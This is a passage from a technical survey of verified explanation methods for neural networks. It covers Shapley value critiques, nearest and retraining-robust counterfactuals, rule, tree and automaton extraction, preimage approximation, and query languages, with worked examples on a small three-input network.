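Critics also objected that the first results covered only Boolean classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva responded with classifiers that have more than two classes. One such classifier returns class 1 whenever x1 is 1, and otherwise returns class 0, 2, 5 or 8, depending on x2 and x3. For the input (1, 2, 2), x1 alone determines the decision, yet its Shapley value is 0, while those of x2 and x3 are non-zero.

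This example is weaker than the Boolean ones because it averages class labels as if they were quantities, so renumbering the classes would change the Shapley values. If the value function records only whether the classifier predicts class 1, x1 gets 0.5 and the other two features get 0, as one would expect. The same change does not help with the four-feature tree, because its output already records only which of two classes it predicts.

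Another objection concerns the definition of relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that the definition comes from logic-based abduction, where researchers have used it since the 1990s. They add that a feature in no subset-minimal set can't be in a smallest set either, so the irrelevant features would still be irrelevant under a stricter definition that counted only the smallest sets.

The definition still measures something different from a Shapley value. One of the axioms behind Shapley values gives 0 to a feature that never changes the value of any coalition. In the four-feature tree, x1 changes the value of most coalitions, so the axiom does not require its Shapley value to be 0. x1 also affects how secure the decision is. While x1 is 0, changing any one of the other features flips the output, but if x1 were 1, no change to them could. A Shapley value includes such effects because it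 averages over partly known inputs, whereas relevance depends only on what is needed to guarantee the decision.

Marques-Silva and Huang see this averaging as a likely cause of the failures, since it includes coalitions they think should not count. They call Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", and Marques-Silva advises against using them where trust matters. The examples prove that a ranking by Shapley value can't serve as a list of the features a decision needs, but not that the values are wrong as average contributions to a score. How much harm results depends on how people read the rankings, and these studies did not test how people read them.

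Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but say they aim to compute a widely used quantity exactly, not to defend its axioms. They suggest other value functions for future work. One such function would reconcile the two sides by setting v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient set and to 0 otherwise. Every irrelevant feature then has a Shapley value of exactly 0, and every relevant one has a positive value. In the three-input network, x1 gets 2/3, and x2 and x3 get 1/6 each. Computing these values requires a perturbation region instead of a baseline. However, the values no longer describe the size of the score, and computing v for one coalition would require a proof instead of a query.

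## How far away the nearest different decision lies

The distance to the nearest counterfactual is the size of the smallest input change that would reverse a decision. Any input with a different decision gives an upper bound on this distance, and range analysis gives a lower bound by proving that every input within some radius gets the same decision.

### Closing in from both sides

The three-input network accepts the input (1, 1, 0). We measure the distance from it to another input as the largest change in any feature. A query shows that the network rejects (0.3, 1, 0.7) with a score of −0.15, so the nearest rejected input is at most 0.7 away.

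Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the distance. If every feature can move by up to r without leaving the cube, the first neuron outputs at least 2 − 2r and the second at most 0.5 + r. The score is therefore at least 1.25 − 3r, which is positive for r up to about 0.416.

Linear bounds prove a larger radius. Up to r = 0.5 the second neuron is always active, so x2 cancels out and the bound is exactly 1.25 − 2r. Beyond that the neuron is unstable, and the bound becomes 1.5 − 2.5r, which stays positive until r reaches 0.6.

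More queries can lower the upper bound. On the line from (0.3, 1, 0.7) back to (1, 1, 0), the network still rejects (0.35, 1, 0.65) but accepts (0.4, 1, 0.6). The rejection lowers the upper bound to 0.65, but the acceptance can't raise the lower bound because the network might reject other inputs at distance 0.6.

Splitting on the second neuron closes the remaining gap. The score is at least 1.25 − 2r if the neuron is active and at least 1.75 − 2r if it is inactive, so no input closer than 0.625 changes the decision. The input (0.375, 1, 0.625) is exactly that far away. It has a score of 0, and the network rejects it.

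The nearest counterfactual also depends on which features can change. If x3 has to stay at 0, the distance grows to 0.875. If x1 has to stay at 1, no counterfactual exists, because {x1} is a sufficient set over the whole cube.

### Searching with a guarantee

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) introduced MACE, which uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance and narrows that distance by binary search. It returns a counterfactual and a lower bound on the nearest distance, so the user knows how much closer another one could be. However, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) report in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* that the solver may never finish, even for a network with 20 neurons.

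Mohammadi and colleagues made the search faster by starting close to the input:

1. Look for a counterfactual within a small distance.
2. If the solver proves that there is none, double the distance and search only the part not yet covered.
3. Once a counterfactual appears, use binary search to find the nearest one to within a chosen tolerance.

With a starting distance of 0.1, the search in the example would find nothing up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, and then succeed between 0.4 and 0.8. Short distances are easier to search because fewer neurons are unstable. Up to 0.4, neither neuron can switch, so the solver doesn't need to split the problem into cases. Before calling the solver, the program computes bounds for each distance range and uses them to rule out cases that cannot occur.

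Mohammadi and colleagues tested three versions, one using an SMT solver, as MACE does, and two using mixed-integer programming. They explained 500 cases from each of three data sets: *Adult* (51 inputs), *COMPAS* (7) and *Credit* (20). The networks had two layers of ten ReLUs. Both mixed-integer versions were much faster than MACE and handled some distance measures for which the SMT-based versions failed.

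DiCE searches for counterfactuals along gradients and does not guarantee how close they are. On these networks, the mixed-integer version that minimises distance directly found closer counterfactuals in less time. DiCE also found no counterfactual for two of the 500 *Adult* cases. However, its running time grew more slowly with network size, so it was faster on some of the larger networks, but its counterfactuals were much further away.

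The guarantee also weakened in practice as the networks grew deeper. In theory, the two mixed-integer versions always find a valid counterfactual, but on *COMPAS* numerical errors in the solver made them fail in 0.9 and 6.3 per cent of cases on average. A user can detect an invalid counterfactual by running it through the network, but it is harder to notice when an error makes the solver miss a nearer one.

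An exact solver can also enforce rules about which changes are possible, such as age never decreasing or a person having exactly one marital status. To offer several counterfactuals, it can require each new one to be at least a set distance from the earlier ones.

### Counterfactuals that survive retraining

The nearest counterfactual lies at the edge of the region of inputs that get the new decision, so even a small change to the network can invalidate it. If a bank tells an applicant to improve their credit rating and then retrains its network, the applicant may make that improvement and still be rejected.

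Range analysis can test whether a counterfactual would still hold if the network's weights changed. The input is a single point, the proposed counterfactual, and each weight and bias may move by up to δ from its present value. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual Δ-robust if the range of scores lies entirely on the side of the new decision. They compute the range with mixed-integer programming. Their method adapts the interval networks of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, who had used interval weights to make a network smaller.

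In the example, a counterfactual has to remain rejected. For (0.3, 1, 0.7), the inputs to the two neurons can each move by up to 3δ. Adding the changes to the output layer gives a highest possible score of

−0.15 + 9.5δ.

The network therefore still rejects this input if no weight or bias moves by more than about 0.0157. At the nearest counterfactual, (0.375, 1, 0.625), even a tiny movement can change the decision because the score is already 0. At (0, 1, 1), at distance 1, the tolerance is about 0.079. An applicant who wants a more robust decision has to make a larger change.

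Jiang and colleagues generate robust counterfactuals by running an existing search, testing the result, and allowing a greater distance if the test fails. Another of their algorithms searches the training data for the nearest case that passes the test. It always succeeds if such a case exists, and its answer resembles a real person. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) includes the worst-case score over all permitted weights as a constraint in the search itself.

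The experiments used four data sets on income, reoffending and credit, and networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons. For ordinary search methods, the share of counterfactuals that passed the test soon fell to zero as δ grew. Two of the robust methods produced counterfactuals that passed in every case.

### How far retraining moves the weights

The proof does not cover a retrained network in which any weight has moved by more than δ. Jiang and colleagues suggest two ways to choose δ. One, for developers who only update the network with some new data, is to measure how far the weights move. In the experiments, the largest change in any weight ranged from almost 0 to about 0.3, depending on the data set and the amount of new data. These figures are averages over five updated networks, so individual updates can exceed them.

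Jiang and colleagues concede that no realistic limit on weight changes exists when the developer retrains the network from scratch, partly because very different weights can produce the same decisions. For example, swapping the two hidden neurons of the three-input network changes both output weights by 2 but leaves the outputs the same. For retraining from scratch, the researchers therefore tune δ by retraining several networks and raising δ until every counterfactual for a set of validation cases remains valid. The values they found were much smaller than those measured after updates with a tenth of the new data.

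In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption that retraining changes a network's weights by at most δ. They trained a network on half of each data set, generated 50 counterfactuals with a proof of robustness to weight changes of up to δ, and then trained a new network on all the data. The weights moved further than δ on all four data sets, and by more than 25 times δ on the credit data, but all the counterfactuals remained valid.

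The proof therefore did not apply to any of the retrained networks, and the counterfactuals survived for another reason. This is probably because the proof covers the worst case, in which every weight moves against the counterfactual, and retraining rarely does that. The margin needed to survive the worst case also protects against larger changes in which the weights don't all move against the counterfactual. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one retrained network per data set, so it can't show how often retraining again would give a worse result.

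### Sampling networks instead of inputs

Marzari and colleagues prove that determining whether any permitted change of weights would alter the decision is NP-complete. They therefore propose APΔS, which randomly samples networks from the permitted range and tests the counterfactual on each one. The bound for clean samples applies again, with networks in place of inputs. If all 1,378 sampled networks give the desired decision, then with 99.9 per cent confidence at least 99.5 per cent of the networks in the range do so.

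This requirement is much weaker than a proof. With δ = 0.02 in the example, the worst combination of changes raises the score of (0.3, 1, 0.7) to 0.04, so the proof fails. But if the 11 weights and biases vary independently and uniformly within that range, most of the changes cancel out. The score then has a standard deviation of about 0.035, and fewer than one network in 10,000 would accept the input.

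APΔS can therefore accept counterfactuals closer to the original case. The table compares APΔS with the proof-based method. Distance is the total change across features, and "valid" is the share of 50 counterfactuals that still worked after retraining.

| Data | Assumed δ | Largest change measured | Distance, proof | Valid, proof | Distance, sampling | Valid, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
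| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.212 | 100% | 0.077 | 100% |
| NO₂ pollution | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.059 | 100% | 0.042 | 100% |
| Small-business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 100% | 0.009 | 100% |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 0.031 | 100% | 0.028 | 94% |

On the diabetes data, sampling cut the required change by almost two thirds without losing any counterfactuals. On the credit data, where the weights had moved furthest, three of the 50 counterfactuals failed. ROAR, an earlier method designed for the same kind of model change but offering no proofs, kept 14 per cent of its counterfactuals valid on the diabetes data and 60 per cent on the credit data.

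The guaranteed confidence falls when APΔS searches for the largest δ that a counterfactual tolerates, because each step is a separate test that could pass by chance. After 20 steps, the confidence for the final value is about 98 per cent. More importantly, the 99.5 per cent refers to networks drawn uniformly from the range, whereas retraining follows the data and may move many weights in a coordinated way.

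*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) makes an assumption about the outputs instead. The weights may change by any amount, but the retrained networks must on average give each input the same score as the original, with little variation on realistic inputs. This assumption suits training from scratch better because it allows changes such as swapped neurons. Marzari and colleagues show that neither assumption implies the other, so a guarantee under one does not automatically hold under the other.

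### Distance to one particular decision

The nearest different decision can matter less than a more distant one. A network may be closest to mistaking a stop sign for a "no passing" sign, while the dangerous mistake would be reading it as a 60 km/h limit. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* presents ViTaX, which lets the user specify the class to guard against.

ViTaX uses the gradient to rank the features by how strongly each affects the score of the named class. It then uses binary search and range analysis to find the largest number of top-ranked features that can all vary by up to ε without the named class's score reaching that of the current class. For 784 pixels this takes about ten proofs. In the example with ε = 0.7, the ranking is x1, x3, x2. No permitted change to x1 alone changes the decision, but changing x1 and x3 together can, so ViTaX returns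 {x1}.

The guarantee covers only changes of at most ε to the returned features, with all other features held fixed. It compares the current class only with the named one, so a third class could still score highest. An optional condition requires the named class to score above all the other alternatives, but the main evaluation did not use it.

ViTaX also returns the features that vary, whereas a sufficient set contains the ones held fixed, so the comparison with VeriX is hard to interpret. On traffic signs, ViTaX returned 31 features on average in 47 seconds, and VeriX returned 765 in 26 minutes. The shorter time is an advantage for a user with one dangerous class in mind, but the shorter list may not be, because it can mean that the network withstands changes to only a few features. Looser bounds also shorten the list. On a small digit network, an exact solver approved 130 pixels and an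 approximate one approved 111, only because the approximate solver could prove less.

A separate test held the returned features fixed and replaced the rest with features from images of the named class. The network predicted a class other than the named one in 97 per cent of trials on digits but only 70 per cent on traffic signs, so the returned features alone do not guarantee the decision.

ViTaX took about a minute per digit on larger networks, with up to 694,000 parameters. These runs used a different solver, CP-Star, which comes from work on probabilistic robustness analysis, so their guarantees are probably statistical, although the paper describes ViTaX's guarantee as deterministic.

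## Rules, regions and automata that cover many inputs

Sufficient sets, Shapley values and counterfactuals all start from a single decision. Someone who wants to know how a network behaves in general needs a description that covers many inputs, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a region of the input space. In the 1990s, some researchers grew a tree by querying the network and measured how often the two agreed, while others used the network's weights to prove rules one at a time.

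### Growing a decision tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which learns a decision tree from a network's outputs. An ordinary tree learner has only the training data, so it chooses the splits near the bottom of the tree from very few examples. TREPAN can generate as many inputs as it needs and query the network for their classes. It works as follows:

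1. Query the network for the class of every training example.
2. Choose the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree.
3. Generate inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to this leaf until there are at least 1,000 examples, and choose the split that best separates the classes.
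4. Query more inputs in each new leaf. If nearly all of them get the same class, stop splitting there.
5. Return to step 2 until the tree has 15 splits or no leaf needs another one.

A leaf passes the check in step 4 if, with 95 per cent confidence, at least 95 per cent of the inputs that reach it get the same class. Anchor sets the same standard for a rule. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, so its queries can combine values that never occur together.

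Each split can test whether at least m of n conditions hold. For example, if the features of the three-input network can only be 0 or 1, the network accepts when x1 = 1, and also when x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. The test "at least two of x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0" gives the same decision as the network on all eight inputs except (1, 0, 1).

The table compares TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the training data alone. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agree.

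| Data set | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 splits | TREPAN splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congress votes | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

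TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. They also had fewer splits, but each split was more complicated. On the promoter data, the tree disagreed with the network on one test case in seven. A user can't tell whether such a tree's decision on a particular input matches the network's without querying the network.

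### Proving rules with intervals

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun proved rules of the form "if every feature lies within a given interval, the class is C". He used validity interval analysis, which assumes that some input satisfies the rule's conditions but gets a different class, then looks for a contradiction.

The analysis keeps an interval for every neuron and narrows these intervals in a forward and a backward phase. In the forward phase, the intervals in one layer limit those in the next, as in interval bound propagation. In the backward phase, a neuron's interval limits the inputs that could have produced it. Linear programming finds the tightest bounds that the constraints on each layer of weights allow. If an interval becomes empty, no counterexample exists and the rule holds.

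Thrun used networks with smooth neurons, but the method also works on the three-input network. To prove the rule "if x1 = 1, accept", we assume that the score is at most 0. The first neuron's output can then exceed the second's by at most 0.25. The table shows how this condition narrows the intervals.

| | x2 | x3 | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 |
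| After one round | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.75 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.25 |

The only input left is (1, 0.5, 1). On this input, the neurons output 1.5 and 1, which gives a score of 0.25 and contradicts the assumption. This proves the rule without splitting into cases, although a single forward pass of intervals gave a lower bound of only −0.75. The backward phase helps because it uses the assumption about the score.

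The method is sound, but it can fail to prove a correct rule because it analyses each layer of weights separately. It also requires solving many linear programs, so Thrun warned that searching through all possible rules could take a very long time.

Thrun suggested several ways to find candidate rules, such as querying the network on a random input and enlarging a box around it for as long as the proof succeeds, or taking rules from a decision tree trained on the same data as the network. Thrun also noted that an earlier search method by Craven and Shavlik, based on sampling and queries, could work with validity interval analysis. The idea of proposing rules with queries and proving them with intervals is therefore about as old as the two methods.

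Thrun tested the approach on a small network with five hidden neurons that had learned how a robot arm's joint angles determine the position of its tip. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Under one rule, a position is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's is at most 27.3 degrees. This rule alone covers 17.1 per cent of all joint positions.

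Later rules covered much less. The first ten covered 30 per cent of the space, the first 1,000 covered 62 per cent, and 10,000 covered 84 per cent. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space on both sides. The proofs apply to the network's estimate of the tip's position, so a proven rule could label a collision as safe if that estimate is wrong.

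Surveys of rule extraction distinguished decompositional methods, which translate individual neurons into rules, from pedagogical methods, which relate the network's inputs directly to its outputs. They called combinations of the two "eclectic". These labels do not match the distinction between queries and range analysis. For example, Zilke's 2015 master's thesis lists validity interval analysis as pedagogical even though it needs the network's weights, presumably because its rules involve only inputs and outputs.

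### Learning with two kinds of question

Theoretical work on exact learning explains what each kind of evidence contributes. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed how a learner can reconstruct an unknown finite automaton by asking two kinds of question. A membership question asks for the correct output on one chosen input. An equivalence question asks whether a proposed description is correct on all inputs, and the answer is "yes" or a counterexample.

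A membership question about a neural network can be answered with an ordinary query. An equivalence question concerns every input, so answering it with certainty generally requires the weights, unless there are few enough inputs to try them all.

The three-input network with features of 0 or 1 shows how the two work together:

1. The learner proposes "accept if x1 = 1".
2. The answer to the equivalence question is a counterexample, (0, 1, 0), which the network accepts.
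3. The learner changes one feature at a time. The network rejects (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 are both necessary here. It accepts (1, 1, 0), so x1 = 0 is not.
4. The learner adds "or if x2 = 1 and x3 = 0", and the next equivalence question gets the answer "yes".

A learner without access to the weights can replace the equivalence question with random tests, which put a likely upper bound on the share of errors but can't rule errors out. TREPAN's check on each leaf is such a test. Validity interval analysis can instead prove that a rule has no exceptions, but a set of proven rules answers the equivalence question only if it covers every input.

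### Automata and decision diagrams

In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav applied Angluin's method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and store what they have read in a list of numbers. They aimed to extract a finite automaton, a diagram with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them after each symbol. They answered each membership question by running the network on the sequence.

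To answer equivalence questions, Weiss and colleagues divide the network's possible states into a finite number of regions. Treating each region as one state gives a second automaton, which they compare with the one the learner proposed. They run the network on any sequence where the two automata disagree. If the learner's automaton was wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise the regions may be too coarse, so they divide them further and continue.

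This method uses the network's internal states but does not prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent. Two states in the same region can lead to different decisions later in a sequence, and the comparison can miss this if both automata make the same mistake. Some recurrent networks may also have no equivalent finite automaton. The method still finds errors effectively, and Weiss and colleagues found misclassified sequences for networks with perfect accuracy on their test data.

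Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) represent a binarized network's decisions within a chosen region by a decision diagram, and prove that the diagram is correct. The diagram tests one feature after another, and several paths can share later tests. For each diagram the learner proposes, a satisfiability solver looks for an input in the region on which the diagram and the network disagree. If the solver finds one, the learner uses it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the diagram is equivalent to the network throughout the region.

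A finished diagram also makes other questions easier to answer. For example, counting the inputs that get a different decision takes time proportional to the diagram's size. However, that size can grow exponentially with the number of features, and each equivalence question can be hard for the solver. The proof also depends on the exact logical encoding that binarized networks allow.

### Answering questions about behaviour

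A user may not need a complete description of a network. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) lets users ask when a controller does something, what it does in a given situation, or which combinations of inputs and outputs occur together. They phrase the questions with predefined terms such as "high speed", which might mean the top 10 per cent of observed speeds.

By default, Fanoos gives a sound answer, which may include extra situations but never leaves out a relevant one. It divides the input space into boxes, uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's output on each, and discards the boxes that can't match the question. It then splits each remaining box into two or three parts and repeats the process.

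For example, suppose a user asks when the three-input network rejects. If the cube is divided into eight equal boxes, interval arithmetic can't rule out rejection in any of them. With 64 boxes it rules out rejection in 12, and with 512 it does so in 220. The remaining boxes fill 57 per cent of the cube, although the network rejects inputs in only 29 per cent of it. The answer therefore lists boxes where the network may reject an input, and the network is certain to accept every input outside them.

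If the question includes the word "usually", Fanoos uses samples instead and reports only situations where it has found matching cases. This avoids exceptions with no practical importance, such as a distance of exactly 10 centimetres when the rule requires more than 10. But sampling can miss rare situations.

Fanoos then translates the boxes into words. It looks for terms that are true throughout a box but false a short distance outside it, and selects a small set of terms that covers all the boxes. If no term fits, it gives the numerical range. When a user asks for a more or less abstract answer, Fanoos can resize or merge the boxes.

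Bayani and Mitsch demonstrated Fanoos on a controller for an inverted double pendulum and on a model of processor use. Fanoos works best on problems with few inputs, because the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Finding the best way to merge boxes is NP-hard, so Fanoos uses a faster method that may leave more boxes than necessary.

### From one decision to a continuous region

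In the three-input network, the sufficient set {x1} guarantees acceptance only when x1 is exactly 1, so it does not cover an applicant with x1 = 0.99. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a formula that guarantees the decision over a continuous region and can describe relationships between features.

Craig interpolation starts from two statements that can't both be true. For example, if a network accepts the input (1, 1, 0), one statement can be that the input is (1, 1, 0) and the other that the network rejects the input. An interpolant is a formula that follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and uses only the variables they share, which here are the input features. An SMT solver can derive an interpolant from its proof that the statements conflict.

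One possible interpolant for the example is

x1 + 0.25x2 − 0.75x3 > 0.25.

The formula for the region follows from the linear lower bound on the score. The region includes (1, 1, 0), and the network accepts every input in it. It fills half the cube and contains about 71 per cent of all accepted inputs. Unlike a sufficient set, the formula also shows how a higher x1 can compensate for a higher x3.

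Labbaf and colleagues tested several interpolation algorithms. The strictest algorithm usually returned a formula for the original input alone, which explains nothing. The table gives the average results for an algorithm that produced larger regions.

| Data | Features | Hidden neurons | Time per case | Inequalities in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 0.04 s | 51 |
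| Obesity | 15 | 40 | 0.30 s | 46 |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 10.4 s | 209 |

Interpolation is fast because it needs only one solver call per explanation. On the heart attack data, by contrast, finding a subset-minimal sufficient set took 13 calls, and widening it into intervals took about 40 more. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, interpolation's running time stayed fairly stable while VeriX's rose steeply. Adding hidden layers slowed interpolation more than it slowed VeriX, probably because interpolation's solver is not optimised for neural networks.

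However, few people can make sense of 51 inequalities. Removing all the unnecessary ones reduced the heart attack formulas to an average of 6.4 inequalities but took eight seconds per case. On the obesity and MNIST data, this step did not finish within the two hours allowed for each data set.

Labbaf and colleagues also produced simpler explanations by fixing all but two of a patient's features. One explanation links a high predicted risk of heart attack to higher age and lower blood pressure. A doctor might question this, since high blood pressure is a well-known risk factor. The proof shows that the network behaves this way when the patient's other features are fixed, not that the relationship is medically correct.

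### Listing every linear piece

In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini describe a region completely by finding every combination of active and inactive neurons that occurs in it. A mixed-integer solver finds one combination at a time, and an added constraint prevents it from returning the same one again. Each combination gives an exact linear model and the part of the region where that model applies.

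The three-input network has only two such parts in the cube. Where x2 + x3 is at least 0.5, the score is x1 − x3 + 0.25, the model LIME found. In the remaining eighth of the cube, the score is x1 + x2 − 0.25, which depends on x2 instead of x3. The exact method therefore returns LIME's model and the boundary beyond which that model is wrong.

To compare features with different scales, Dethise and Canini multiply each coefficient by the range of its feature. They can also restrict the search to inputs for which a particular class scores highest. They acknowledge that the method does not scale to large models such as image classifiers, because there can be so many combinations.

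### Approximating all inputs with a given output

The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) approximates the preimage of a decision with polytopes, which are regions bounded by linear inequalities. An under-approximation lies inside the preimage, so every input in it produces the decision. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage but may also include other inputs.

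Linear bounds on the score give both an inner and an outer approximation of the preimage. For acceptance by the three-input network, the lower bound gives the region found above, which covers 71 per cent of the preimage. The best upper bound gives the region x1 − x3 ≥ −0.25, which contains every accepted input and is 1.5 per cent larger than the preimage. Splitting on the second neuron makes both descriptions exact, with one polytope for each case.

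For larger networks, PREMAP repeatedly splits the part of the input space where the approximation seems worst and computes new bounds for both halves. It uses random samples to decide where to split and how to adjust the slopes of the bounds. Poor samples can make the approximation less precise, but each polytope remains correct because the linear bounds hold for every input in it.

The table shows results for under-approximations. Coverage is the estimated share of the preimage that the polytopes contain.

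| Task | Hidden layers | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1 of 21 neurons | 15 | 91% | 11 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 of 64 | 66 | 76% | 31 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, a control task | 2 of 256 | 677 | 75% | 590 s |
| MNIST, all pixels change by up to 0.09 | 6 of 100 | 563 | 75% | 366 s |
| MNIST, any change to an 8-by-7 patch in a corner | 6 of 100 | 954 | 21% | 677 s |

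An exact method averaged 6,363 seconds on the collision avoidance networks and needed 131 polytopes. PREMAP is much faster, but hundreds of polytopes are no easier to read than a long list of rules, so its results are more useful for calculations than as explanations for people.

One such calculation gives a proven lower bound on a rule's precision when all matching inputs are equally likely. For x3 = 0 in the three-input network, the polytope from the linear lower bound contains 93.75 per cent of the matching inputs, so the rule's precision is at least 93.75 per cent. After one split, the bound reaches the true value of 96.875 per cent. For larger networks, such a proof requires exact polytope volumes, which take a lot of computation, so PREMAP estimates them by sampling during its search.

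This matters when the reported coverage is close to 100 per cent. On one MNIST problem, α,β-CROWN could not determine within its time limit whether any permitted change would alter the decision. PREMAP found two polytopes in three seconds that appeared to cover the whole region. That result is much more informative than "unknown", but it does not prove that the decision never changes, because the samples could have missed a small gap.

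In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025) made PREMAP faster by tightening its bounds, sampling more and choosing better neurons to split. They tested it on traffic-sign images in which a small patch at a fixed position could take any colours. For a convolutional network with 28,800 neurons in its first layer, 342 of the 500 test cases needed splitting. The new version reached 90 per cent coverage within ten minutes on 185 of these, and the old version on 54. On Dubinsrejoin, where the new version split on neurons instead of input features, it reached only 21 per cent coverage in ten minutes.

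Björklund and colleagues also used PREMAP to find important parts of an image. It considers every possible content of a patch instead of a single replacement. For an image of a 5, sampling suggested that the network was robust to a four-by-four patch anywhere, but coverage was low for some patches where changes could help turn the 5 into an 8. Low coverage could help developers decide where to look more closely, but it only means that the proof is difficult there, and the decision may still never change.

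## What access to the weights adds, and what proofs about inputs leave out

All the proofs so far needed the network's weights, even though many of the questions were only about the function it computes, such as whether x1 = 1 guarantees acceptance. Other questions are about the neurons that compute this function. *Query Languages for Neural Networks*, by Grohe, Standke and colleagues, compares two formal languages, one for each kind of question.

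### Two languages for questions about a network

The black-box language is first-order logic over the real numbers, with a symbol F for the network's function. A formula can do arithmetic, compare numbers, apply F to them, and say "for every number" (∀) or "there is a number" (∃). For the three-input network, this formula states that {x1} is a sufficient set over the cube:

∀x2 ∀x3 (if 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 1, then F(1, x2, x3) > 0).

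"Black box" here means only that formulas can't mention neurons. Someone who could only query the network couldn't determine whether this formula is true, because it covers infinitely many inputs. Grohe and colleagues evaluate such formulas by translating the weights into a definition of F and applying a general procedure for real arithmetic.

The white-box language, FO(SUM), treats the network as a graph with weights on its edges, much as a database might store it. Its formulas range over neurons instead of real numbers and can add up values over many neurons. With one hidden layer and three inputs, the score is

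b(out) + Σ w(u, out) · ReLU(b(u) + w(in1, u)x1 + w(in2, u)x2 + w(in3, u)x3),

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons u, w gives the weight of an edge, and b gives the constant that a neuron adds.

A formula can use this expression to find useless neurons, whose removal changes the score for a given input by less than some ε. For (1, 1, 0), removing the first neuron lowers the score from 1.25 to −0.75, and removing the second raises it to 1.75. With ε = 0.6, only the second neuron is useless.

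The black-box language can't express this query, because networks that compute the same function can give different answers to it. Suppose we replace the first neuron with four copies, each with a quarter of its output weight. The function stays the same, but removing one copy lowers the score by only 0.5, so every neuron is now useless.

### What each language can express

FO(SUM) cannot quantify over all numbers between 0 and 1, but it can still express sufficiency if the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed and the question uses only linear arithmetic. The main theorem of Grohe and colleagues shows that for every such black-box question, one FO(SUM) formula gives the right answer on all ReLU networks with those numbers of inputs and layers.

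The formula divides the input space into cells on which the network is affine. The neurons determine the cell boundaries, so each cell can be identified by a few neurons and the cells can be checked one by one. With x1 = 1, there are two cells, the same two cases that branch and bound examined. Branch and bound stops dividing a region once the bounds settle it, whereas the formula always uses the full division.

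FO(SUM) can also answer some questions about the function that the black-box language can't express, such as whether the integral of a function with one input is zero. To prove that the black-box language can't express this, Grohe and colleagues take two finite sets of numbers and construct a function with an upward spike at each number in the first set and an equally large downward spike at each number in the second. The integral is zero exactly when the sets have the same size, and the black-box language can't compare the sizes of two sets. FO(SUM) can compute the integral by adding up the pieces, so it can also express Shapley values that average over all values of the absent features.

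FO(SUM) works this way only if the number of layers is known. Otherwise, the only questions about the function it can express are those with the same answer for every network. For example, it can't express the question of whether the output is 0 when the input is 0. Each formula can only cover a limited distance in the graph, and adding chains of neurons can move the relevant parts beyond that distance without changing the function.

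*Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) describes an extension with recursion that can evaluate networks of any depth. Unrestricted recursion can square a number at every layer, which soon produces numbers too long to write down. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) therefore studies a version that does not combine recursion with multiplication. Queries in this version take polynomial time, but unless P = NP, none of them can verify whether a network's output is zero everywhere.

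### How hard the main questions are

Grohe reports that deciding whether a ReLU network ever gives a non-zero output is NP-complete, even if the network has only one input. The problem remains NP-hard if that input is restricted to values between 0 and 1.

**Checking a sufficient set** is at least as hard. We can replace the output of any such network with its absolute value, which needs two more ReLUs, and let a positive output mean "accept". We then query the network at input 0. If the network accepts this input, a non-zero output exists. If the network rejects it, the empty set is sufficient for that decision exactly when the output is zero everywhere. A true claim of sufficiency may have no short proof, so every known complete verifier can take exponential time on some networks.

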